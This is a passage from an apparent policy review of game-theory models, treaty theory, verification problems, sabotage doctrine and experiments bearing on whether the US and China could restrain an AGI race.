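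Both countries lose *c* even if the cautious one wins, so one country holding back alone does not prevent the loss. This is a harsh assumption. If they lost *c* only when an accelerating country won, any *c* above about 53 would make caution the dominant strategy, with the other numbers unchanged.

In the repeated version, AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability, here called *h*, and its arrival ends the game. Until then, the countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress. Each gets C if both stay at the baseline and D if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gets F.

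If each country has to choose one pace for the whole race, mutual caution is an equilibrium when

[*h*/(1 − *h*)] × [(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*] < C − F.

Abraham and colleagues list a low chance of AGI in any one round as one of the conditions that help cooperation. In this version, it helps only if caution has a higher payoff than accelerating alone in the rounds before AGI (C above F). If accelerating alone has the higher payoff, a longer wait for AGI gives a country more rounds in which to receive that payoff.

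Countries that can respond to each other do better. Under grim trigger, mutual caution holds when

*c* + [(1 − *h*)/*h*](C − D) > *h*(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) + (1 − *h*)(F − D).

The left side measures what a state loses by cheating. The state suffers the harm of the reckless race that follows and gives up the better returns from mutual caution over all the rounds expected before AGI. The right side measures what it gains in the single round before its rival responds. The value of better odds is multiplied by *h* because they matter only if AGI arrives in that round.

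Whether restraint holds can depend on how likely AGI is to arrive in each round. Take the earlier numbers with *c* = 10, which make a single round a prisoner's dilemma, and let C = 3, D = 1 and F = 5. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 12 and the right side is 10, so restraint holds. At 70 percent, the left side is 10.9 and the right side is 12.4, so restraint fails. The researchers write that if both governments think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, they are "effectively locked in a prisoner's dilemma." But in their own repeated game, restraint can hold even when a single round is a prisoner's dilemma.

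They assume that a country discovers a breach after one round. If breaches stay hidden for longer, the tolerable lag depends heavily on how near AGI is:

| Chance that AGI arrives in a given round | Longest lag at which restraint survives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 rounds |
| 30% | 2 rounds |
| 50% | 1 round |
| 70% | none |

So inspectors who are quick enough to protect an agreement while AGI is remote may be too slow once it is close.

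The model's most optimistic assumption is that head starts don't last. A country that accelerates in secret for five rounds is back to even odds once its rival responds, with no advantage left from those rounds. In Aschenbrenner's breakout scenario, by contrast, a head start decides the outcome. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the two countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, and they name both assumptions as ones to relax in future work.

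### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which head starts can last but there is no finish line. They examine when two competitors would pace themselves, meaning deliberately limit the speed of frontier development without halting it.

Each competitor chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable competitor is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) generally grows with the distance above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches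 up with the more capable competitor. A disaster permanently ends both competitors' profits.

A competitor's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Racing adds 1 − *g* to the speed of development compared with pacing along the threshold. If both race, each competitor's profits therefore grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If only one races, its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)α. The equilibria depend on how the hazard compares with these two numbers. Since the hazard changes during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use in this comparison the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

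| Hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | above 1 | Only pacing |

When only racing is an equilibrium, the game is a deadlock, because both competitors prefer a race to mutual pacing. The middle region is a stag hunt. In the top region, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival always races, because neither is above the threshold until the rival catches up. No region is a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival that sees every acceleration immediately can match it before it produces a useful lead.

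Faster safety research favors pacing here. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the boundaries in the table drop to 0.1 and 0.2. In the three-number model, safer technology could instead tempt states to leave a pause. The results differ because a higher *g* lets competitors develop faster while pacing, so they give up less by not racing.

Starting late makes pacing harder. If two evenly matched competitors are only a little above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far enough above it, they race instead, because pausing would mean giving up too much growth and the danger would continue throughout the pause.

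Secrecy brings the temptation to cheat back. In an extension, rivals see a new capability only when its owner deploys it, after a fixed lag. A competitor that secretly races for that long builds up a lasting lead before anyone reacts. In the bottom region no lag is short enough for pacing, and in the top region pacing survives any lag. In between, there is a longest lag that pacing can survive. With the numbers in the table, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that is the same at every distance above the threshold, it works out as follows, in units of time in which a racing competitor gains one unit of capability:

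| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any |

An agreement can hold under more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to outside evaluators working inside the company.

The players in this model are profit-maximizing firms. Fudenberg and Koh's only comment on states is that their results "might also apply to US-China AI competition." Some differences between states and firms would favor restraint. The firms lose only their profits in a disaster, whereas a government would presumably also count its citizens' lives. States that care mainly about relative power gain little when both advance, so α − β would be close to zero and the deadlock region would almost vanish. However,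 a lead in the model brings its benefits gradually and never lets its holder disarm the rival, so the result offers little reassurance to a government that fears being disarmed.

### Stopping first, stopping together

Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied a harsher case, in which each firm races until it stops for good and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever is an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. If the average delay is short enough, both firms eventually stop, though each would prefer the other to stop first. They race past the point where they would have stopped under perfect monitoring, by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

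Each firm may also suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. The paper calls this type "crazy," but a government that thought disaster very unlikely would act the same way. If this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

Improving monitoring only partway can break an agreement that worked before, at least if it relies on both sides stopping together without confirmation. In one of the paper's examples, disaster is so likely that a firm might stop even if it saw only an 8 percent chance that its rival was willing to. When news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the two firms can agree to stop on the same date. When it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, they cannot, because the news comes quickly enough that each would rather keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. Below 0.56 units, a firm is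 better off stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In the model, two states decide when to deploy AGI, and the first deployment ends the game. That deployment is more likely to be safe if more time has been spent on safety research. The winner takes most or all of the value, but a disaster harms both states equally.

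Suppose that AGI is worth 50, deploying it costs 10, it has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything.

| Cost of a disaster to each state | Deploying first | Rival deploys first | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −10 | −40 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −370 | −400 | 0 |

Deploying first beats following by 30 in both rows. The expected damage from a disaster is the same for leader and follower, so it drops out of the comparison, however large it is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Being first is better than being second whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5. If a disaster does 200 in damage, deployment has a positive expected value only when AGI is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region," where states deploy at an expected loss. The region grows as the potential damage increases, and extends to 512.5 if a disaster does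 2,000 in damage.

This comparison omits the last column of the table. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the state does not. But deployment brings a loss in the suicide region, so a state would wait if it knew its rival would wait too. The region is therefore a stag hunt, and Tan describes its worse equilibrium, in which both states deploy.

Mutual waiting could still break down. If both states expect AGI to become so valuable that somebody will eventually deploy it at a profit, each has a reason to deploy slightly before the other, which pushes deployment earlier and earlier. Whether this happens depends on the value of waiting, which Tan leaves for future research. The claim that greater danger cannot deter a race therefore holds for a state whose rival is about to deploy, but it has not been proven for a state whose rival might wait.

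Concern about safety can also speed up this race. If a state thinks its own AGI would have an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, and a disaster would lower its payoff by 200, then getting there first adds an extra 20 to its expected payoff. Each state may believe that its own AGI would be the safer one.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is for developers to post collateral, which they would forfeit by deploying without independent safety certification. Full deterrence would require collateral worth twice each state's loss from a disaster, which Tan concedes nobody could pay, and there is no authority above states to hold the money. The second remedy, sharing the prize, looks more practical. With the loss from a disaster set at 200, guaranteeing the loser 44 percent of AGI's value would remove the suicide region. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022)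 models a related bargain that needs no outside enforcer, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

Root finds that repetition can strengthen the incentive to compete. He starts with a one-round game of mutual sabotage and adds, in turn, "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play and preemptive strikes. Each of these makes competing more attractive. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which repetition deters cheating only if the victim can still punish it. Only his last addition, shared risks that build up over time, allows for cooperation.

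### When knowing about the rival helps

Monitoring reveals how capable a rival is as well as whether it is cheating. Close rivals who know each other's capabilities are tempted to cut corners on safety, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* found such openness safer than secrecy except in highly decisive races. Under secrecy, a weak state assumes that it is behind and takes risks with safety.

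In one simulation, public knowledge is the more dangerous condition only if a lead of 7 percent of the full range of capability gives a state more than roughly a 65 percent chance of winning. If the chance is lower, public knowledge is safer.

The researchers' Cold War cases show both effects. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of that buildup. In the case of Sputnik, information had the opposite effect. The launch publicly showed the United States that a close rival had moved ahead, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite program he had allowed to drift. The researchers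 chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb would take, and American spending rose steeply. On this model, states should open their programs to each other early, while nobody knows exactly what it takes to win.

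States choose their precautions only once in this model, so neither can punish the other. The researchers acknowledge that information plays a different role when agreements are possible, because each state can then make its conduct depend on the other's. An inspectorate would deter cheating, but near the end of a close race it might also show the trailing state that it was about to lose. Tan expects verification to calm the early stages of a race but set off a sprint at the end, and recommends combining it with a shared prize.

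### Why the models disagree

| Model | What ends the game | When a rival can respond | Effect of a costlier or likelier disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | AGI, at an unknown date | After one round | Makes restraint easier |
| Fudenberg and Koh, September | Only a disaster | At once, or after a fixed lag | Makes pacing easier |
| Fudenberg and Koh, July | A disaster, unless both stop | After a random delay | Makes stopping easier |
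| Tan | The first deployment | Never | Does not deter deployment |

The models differ most in the last column because they rest on different assumptions about what a rival does when the other state holds back. In Tan's model the rival deploys anyway, so restraint prevents nothing and the size of the disaster is irrelevant. In the others the rival may hold back too, and then the danger gives both states a reason to do so. Citing the suicide region against a treaty therefore assumes that the treaty would not change what the rival does, which is the point in dispute.

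The models also differ on what a head start is worth. In Abraham and colleagues' model it disappears when the rival responds, in the September model it lasts and brings extra profit, and in Tan's it can decide the whole outcome. No theorem can establish which is right, because that depends on how quickly AI capabilities turn into military power and whether a rival can catch up through copying, theft or sabotage.

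Every model here also assumes that most players calculate their best strategy correctly. In the evolutionary models of The Anh Han and others, players instead copy whatever has worked for their neighbors.

There is more agreement on timing. In the extended RAND model, a shorter delay is enough to break restraint as AGI comes closer. In the September model, pacing fails once capabilities are too far ahead of safety. Tan expects a sprint when deployment is near, and openness becomes riskier as a race becomes more decisive. Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States has a clear lead before offering China a deal. These models imply that an agreement made then would need faster inspections, or a larger share of the prize for China, than one made today.

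## Theories of why states make, keep and break agreements

In the game theory models, an agreement is a choice between racing and holding back. Real agreements also have terms to negotiate, a set of member states, and domestic opponents. Scholars of international politics have studied these features for decades, mostly in agreements on tariffs, pollution and nuclear weapons, and some of their theories fit AI better than others.

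### How many members, and how deep a promise

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups provide too little of whatever benefits all their members. Suppose a state loses 10 by holding back a dangerous technology, and its restraint produces benefits of 40, shared equally among all states. If there are two states, each gets 20 from its own restraint, so it holds back whatever the other does. If there are ten, each gets only 4 from its own restraint, so none holds back, although each would be 30 better off if all ten did. Olson expected large groups to need "selective incentives", meaning rewards only for members who contribute or penalties only for those who don't.

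Olson's theory assumes that every contribution helps, even if nobody else contributes, but one state's restraint in a winner-takes-all AI race may change only who causes the disaster. The theory is therefore a weak basis for expecting an agreement just because few states can build frontier AI. It is a better guide to the work around an agreement, such as funding inspectors or publishing safety research, because states that contribute nothing benefit from that too.

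Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, asked how much states can achieve when nobody can force them to join or to stay. An agreement enforces itself only if no member can gain by cheating and the others would want to punish any member that cheated.

The second test is harder to pass. In the ten-state example, suppose that when a member cheats, the others suspend their own restraint until the cheat has fully restrained itself, alone, for one round. During that round each of the others gets 4 and gives up nothing. If forgiving the cheat would instead bring each of them a usual treaty gain above 4, they would rather forgive, and a cheat who knows this has no reason to fear punishment. When *k* members each promise a fraction *d* of full restraint, the usual gain is *d*(4*k* − 10), so the treaty enforces itself only if this is at most 4. The table assumes that states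 are patient enough to make amends after cheating.

| Members | Most that each can promise | Gain to each member | Total restraint, in full-restraint states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 67% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 40% | 4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 13% | 4 | 1.3 |

States can have a treaty that demands a lot from a few members or one that demands little from many. The more a treaty with many members is worth to them, the less willing they are to suspend it because one member cheats.

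This trade-off disappears when a treaty has only two members. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better while the other makes amends than it does in normal cooperation, so it is always willing to punish. Barrett's reason for expecting shallow treaties would therefore not apply to an AI treaty between the United States and China. The problem would return if the treaty had to cover every country able to train a dangerous system, and the number of such countries will probably grow. The scheme also assumes that a state that cheats wants to be readmitted, but a state with a decisive lead would not.

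### Bargaining before enforcement

Two books from 1984, Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* and Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony*, made the modern case that rivals can cooperate without a world government. Axelrod argued that states that expect to meet again can sustain cooperation through reciprocity, answering restraint with restraint and defection with defection. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of spy satellites, where each superpower could leave the other's alone as long as the other did the same. Keohane added that international institutions help by spreading information about what states are doing and settling what counts as a breach. They also tie issues together, so a state that cheats on one puts more at risk.

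An AI institution could do all of this, but reciprocity fails if a breakout leaves the victim unable to retaliate, as in the repeated games. Fearon sees the same problem in civil wars, where a faction that seizes the state can permanently weaken its opponents.

Fearon's main argument is about bargaining, because there are always many possible treaties and states have to choose one before they can enforce it. A long shared future makes a treaty easier to enforce, as in the repeated games, but it also makes good terms more valuable, so each side holds out longer.

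In his model, two states can split the benefits of cooperation, worth 1 a year, in two ways, and each state holds out for the deal that favors it. Once one gives in, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal the other wanted. The figures below use his formulas and assume that each state loses 0.2 a year without an agreement and that a state that cheats gets 1.2 a year until the other notices. The last column gives the average time to agreement if neither state gives in at once.

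| Possible splits | Discount rate | Longest detection lag at which either deal holds | Average time spent holding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 or 40–60 | 10% a year | 5.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 60–40 or 40–60 | 2% a year | 28 years | 8.3 years |
| 80–20 or 20–80 | 10% a year | 3.4 years | 7.5 years |
| 80–20 or 20–80 | 2% a year | 17 years | 37.5 years |

When states become five times as patient, they can tolerate inspectors who take five times as long to detect cheating, but they also bargain for five times as long. Lopsided deals need faster inspection and take longer to negotiate, because the state with the smaller share has more reason to cheat.

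A standoff ends sooner when states lose more while it lasts. If each state lost 1 a year without an agreement, the 8.3 years in the second row would fall to 3.6. So governments that feared an AI race would settle faster than governments that thought it only expensive. In talks among many states, a state that holds out also risks the others signing without it. That risk would do little to hurry the United States or China, because an agreement on frontier AI that left out either would be worth little to the rest.

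The model assumes that the two deals on offer stay the same however long the states wait, but in a technology race, a state that expects its lead to grow can expect better terms later. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, reasoned this way about nuclear arms in June 1955. He wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that American officials of the 1950s were in a deadlock. Fearon thinks they instead found the race costly but expected the Soviets to give in first. Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then make China an offer is the same strategy.

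A government may also refuse to negotiate because it expects cheating to go undetected. States that expect this have no reason to bargain seriously, so serious talks tend to happen only where monitoring is already feasible, and the arguments in those talks are mostly about terms. The absence of serious talks on AI, like the race itself, would therefore be poor evidence that governments do not want an agreement.

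### What high compliance proves

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that governments generally tend to keep their treaties, although they regarded this as a working assumption that nobody could verify by counting. In their view, governments seldom break a treaty as a calculated decision to cheat. More often, the treaty was ambiguous, the government lacked the means to carry it out, or circumstances changed. They therefore favored clearer rules, technical help and openness, and thought punishment did little good.

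*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states may keep their treaties because they choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. It illustrates this with a school board member who finds that the orchestras in her district make few mistakes even though the district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestras now play easier pieces. The paper defines the depth of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what its members would have done without it.

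In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. If both agree to cut them by 5 percent, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

Both accounts can be true, but of different treaties. Some breaches of an AI agreement would be honest mistakes of the kind Chayes and Chayes describe, since a developer may discover what a system can do only after training it. But an agreement to slow frontier development would be very deep, and Downs and colleagues have the better argument about deep agreements. If governments signed a treaty requiring safety tests that their companies already run, compliance would probably be excellent, but it would be almost no evidence of whether they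 would keep a treaty to slow development.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. That is a serious warning, but it does not explain why such agreements are missing. The powers may have preferred to race, failed to agree on terms, or had no acceptable way to check on each other.

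### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the last of these reasons is the main one. They regard fear of cheating, the usual explanation for arms races, as incomplete, because military forces are not inherently hard to observe and a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect its forces. They ask why states so often refuse such inspections.

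Their answer is that inspections reveal more than they are meant to. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. A workable agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the other state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose deterring a secret program requires an 80 percent chance of catching it, but any inspections with more than a 60 percent chance of doing so would expose the country's air defenses. No level of inspection can then satisfy both sides.

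The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting the breach and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see a breach at once and respond as fast as it would without a treaty. Neither side would be in a worse military position than in an open race, and both would save the cost of racing.

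This matters for Aschenbrenner's argument because it means that a short breakout time does not by itself rule out an agreement. However, the result depends on the injured state being able to respond as if it had never held back. A country that had disbanded its research teams could not do that, but one that had kept them working at an agreed pace might come close.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction sustained foreign suspicions and contributed to the invasion of 2003. Fearon quotes a conversation in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev expressed a similar worry about American inspectors to the diplomat Averell Harriman.

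Coe and Vaynman also study the interwar great powers and the Cold War superpowers, and calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races but does not establish that the states would have reached agreements if inspections had been harmless. Fearon's reading of the 1950s suggests that Washington had other reasons to refuse.

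The problem is worst when the restricted item is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian goods, and when it is kept near other secrets. It is also worse for a closed state than for one whose press already reports most of what inspectors would see. Producing the material for nuclear bombs takes a few large, slow plants, so inspectors can check it without seeing much else. But a state can turn the material into weapons at almost any military base.

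Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects the prospects for cooperation. In a chapter of the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they apply the idea to AI, which they place in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI can be almost identical, and AI is used throughout the economy and armed forces. To find out what a model is for, inspectors might need its algorithms, training data and plans for its use. By contrast, inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the country's tanks and aircraft.

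The argument is strong against a treaty that allows civilian AI and bans military AI. It is weaker against a limit on how much computing power anyone may use to train a system, because an inspector would not need to know what the system is for. Such a limit resembles the ban on producing bomb material if training needs large facilities that are hard to hide.

### Relative gains and politics at home

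A treaty that both sides could verify might still fail because one side would gain more than the other. Joseph Grieco made this "relative gains" objection prominent in 1988. If an AI agreement were worth 3 units a year to the United States and 5 to China, both would be better off, but the United States might fear that China would turn its larger gain into power and use it to extract concessions later.

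Fearon replies that this blocks an agreement only if two conditions hold. The state that gains more must be unable to promise not to exploit its advantage, and the two states must be unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance. In the example, a payment of 1 from China to the United States would leave each with 4. Fearon notes that proponents of the objection have not explained when the second condition should hold. It may hold for AI, because a technological lead is harder to divide than money. If a treaty froze the two countries' capabilities while one was ahead, annual payments might not make up for the other's disadvantage.

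States sign treaties they hope will favor them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that policymakers have usually pursued several together. The Nixon administration did so in the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. So a government that seeks an advantage from an AI treaty may still be negotiating in good faith, though the other government must also see some benefit in it.

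Governments also need agreement at home. In 1988 Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a game on two levels, in which a negotiator needs terms that both the foreign government and domestic interests will accept. Duck of Minerva (2013), a political science blog, describes a common theory that treaties work by mobilizing citizens who want their government to comply. It adds Stephen Chaudoin's point that treaties also mobilize those who stand to lose.

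The likely losers from an AI treaty include the companies that would have to slow down. Olson's theory suggests that they would be effective opponents, because a few firms with billions at stake organize more easily than millions of citizens who each have a slight interest in safety. Their stated objections might also differ from their real ones. Fearon reports that American military officers who disliked the terms of arms agreements often objected to the monitoring instead, because that complaint was more acceptable.

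Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's summary of the book.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and firms form a cartel. It would require military AI to carry identifying marks or run on distinct hardware, so that rivals could tell it from civilian AI. Firms would join to sell to governments at a premium and to avoid exclusion from large markets. Because the proposal works with the firms' interests, it would leave everyone free to develop AI as fast as before. But it would keep military systems visible, which might make later limits possible.

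### Withdrawal and sanctions

When a state cheats, the simplest penalty is for the others to stop complying too. Downs and colleagues point out that the penalty need not resemble the offense, as long as the cheating state loses at least as much as it gained.

Some doubt that democracies would impose it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington becomes so attached to the process of arms control that it is reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Barrett's second test helps explain why, since those who value a treaty most have the most to lose by suspending it. Articles in the national security outlet War on the Rocks are more hopeful, finding that arms control is possible even in tense periods and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

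Governments could reduce the problem by writing the response to a breach into the treaty, so that a proven breach suspends everyone's obligations unless the governments vote to keep them. They would still have to agree that a breach had occurred before the cheating state's lead became decisive.

Economic sanctions let the injured states punish a cheat without giving up their own restraint. Chayes and Chayes object that sanctions succeed mostly against weak and vulnerable countries, and that only major powers can impose them alone. The United States and China are neither weak nor easy to isolate. Vaynman and Volpe note that Chinese firms such as DeepSeek kept producing competitive models despite American restrictions on advanced chips.

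But those restrictions were not a penalty for breaking an agreement, and China could not have ended them by keeping one. A threat to cut off chips only after a breach would give a state a reason to comply. Cutting them off might also slow the forbidden program directly, because the AI supply chain has several chokepoints, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note. The threat would not deter a state that could make enough advanced chips itself.

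### Technology as payment

A leader can pay a rival to stay out of the race instead of threatening it, but money is an unreliable form of payment. If the leader pays over time, it has no reason to continue once it is so far ahead that the rival can no longer threaten to catch up. A rival that foresees this will refuse the deal. If the rival gets the whole sum in advance, it can take the money and race anyway.

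*The IAEA Solution* explores a bargain in which one state gives another technology in return for restraint. In the model, two states accumulate ordinary AI knowledge, which is useful in itself, until one of them crosses an unknown threshold and obtains "transformative AI". This brings the winner a lasting benefit and does the loser lasting harm. Research before that point can cause accidents that harm both. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap stays the same, so the laggard could always rejoin the race if the leader stopped sharing.

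Whether both sides accept the bargain depends on the size of the gap between them. In one of the paper's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race than share. Both prefer the bargain only when the gap is two. Higher stakes can make agreement possible. If the harm from losing the race is 1 per period instead of 4, the bargain fails at every gap, because the leader is no longer willing to share to avoid a race.

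The bargain can survive even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. It can do so when transformative AI is probably far off, or when accidents are likely or severe, because cheating is then not worthwhile. Secret research becomes more attractive as transformative AI gets closer.

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. It offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Sharing knowledge this way may help a rival build what it has promised not to build. Stafford and Trager acknowledge evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, but one of the same studies finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons program less likely. A harder problem for AI is that the country that is behind must accept that its rival will reach transformative AI first. Egypt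 could accept a similar position on nuclear weapons, but a great power that expects to be dominated if it comes second probably would not.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the United States and China should share advanced AI. They reject a halt to development because advanced AI, unlike a missile, would also cure diseases and create wealth. They note that copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could let its rival catch up at once by sharing. But a promise to share would not be credible, since either country could keep its best model secret. They therefore propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one and funding the merged laboratory well enough to keep it ahead of all others. Each country would get its own version of the model and about half of the computing power to run it.

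Either government would still be tempted to cheat by using what its researchers learned at the joint laboratory in a secret national one. Goldstein and Salib answer that the joint laboratory would have the best researchers and the most computing power, so a secret competitor would start well behind. That holds only while both governments send most of their resources there, and someone would have to check that they did. Goldstein and Salib's case against a halt is also weaker against pacing, which would delay the benefits of AI without giving them up.

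### Threats to disable a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their account, a state that saw a rival close to a decisive lead would sabotage the rival's project. It might start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if necessary, go on to strike power plants or data centers. Because states would expect this, none would openly bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

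Withdrawal and sanctions may come too late to matter after a breakout, whereas sabotage could prevent one.

Sabotage may not work, however. Karl Mueller writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the American AI industry is large and mostly privately owned, with much duplication. Even a government that wanted to reassure its rivals by leaving the industry open to attack would find that difficult. Research ideas and copies of a model would also survive the destruction of a building.

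If sabotage did work, it could start a war. The attacker may believe nobody will trace a covert attack, which weakens any threat of retaliation. A state losing the race may also accept damage to its own projects to do greater damage to the leader's. A limited attack on a nuclear power can escalate. Precise red lines make threats more believable, but Mueller warns that they also let a rival safely go right up to them.

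In the same collection, Fearon questions whether coming second would be bad enough to justify the risk. He doubts that AI will enable a first strike to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The attacker could never test the whole operation in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect key systems from outside networks. If he is right, a state that lost the AI race could still deter invasion. But leaders act on what they believe, as Mueller stresses, so a government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might attack anyway.

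Defenders of the strategy can reply that governments would consider sabotage in such a crisis with or without a doctrine, and that discussing the limits beforehand is safer. The threat might be more stable as the last resort in a treaty, if the parties agreed on what counts as a breach and gave the accused state time to answer. Inspection would still be needed, because a state cannot disable a project it has not found.

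## Experiments, war games and simulated players

Game theory and theories of cooperation predict what states will do from assumptions about what they want. In experiments, researchers put people in a simplified version of the problem and record what they choose. They cannot run such experiments on governments, so they have studied students, online volunteers, war gamers and, more recently, language models.

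### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of online volunteers play companies in a technological race. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Players also earned points every round, 1 each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe development, that player got 2.4 points and the other 0.6.

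A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The middle columns below show what each player could expect to earn in an average race of nine rounds if both always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
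|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 56% |

At the two higher risk levels, participants chose unsafe development more than half the time, although both players would have earned far more by staying safe. The prize may explain this, because a single unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe wins all 100 points. In a nine-round race, that move brings only a 10 percent risk of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

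Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that play would be safer at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people's taste for gambling, measured separately, would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither. Unsafe play was more common in a 10 percent condition that the researchers added later, but 69 percent of the participants in that condition were South African, compared with 23 percent at 60 percent risk and 43 percent at 90 percent. The difference in unsafe play is not statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality and for the influence of paired players on each other.

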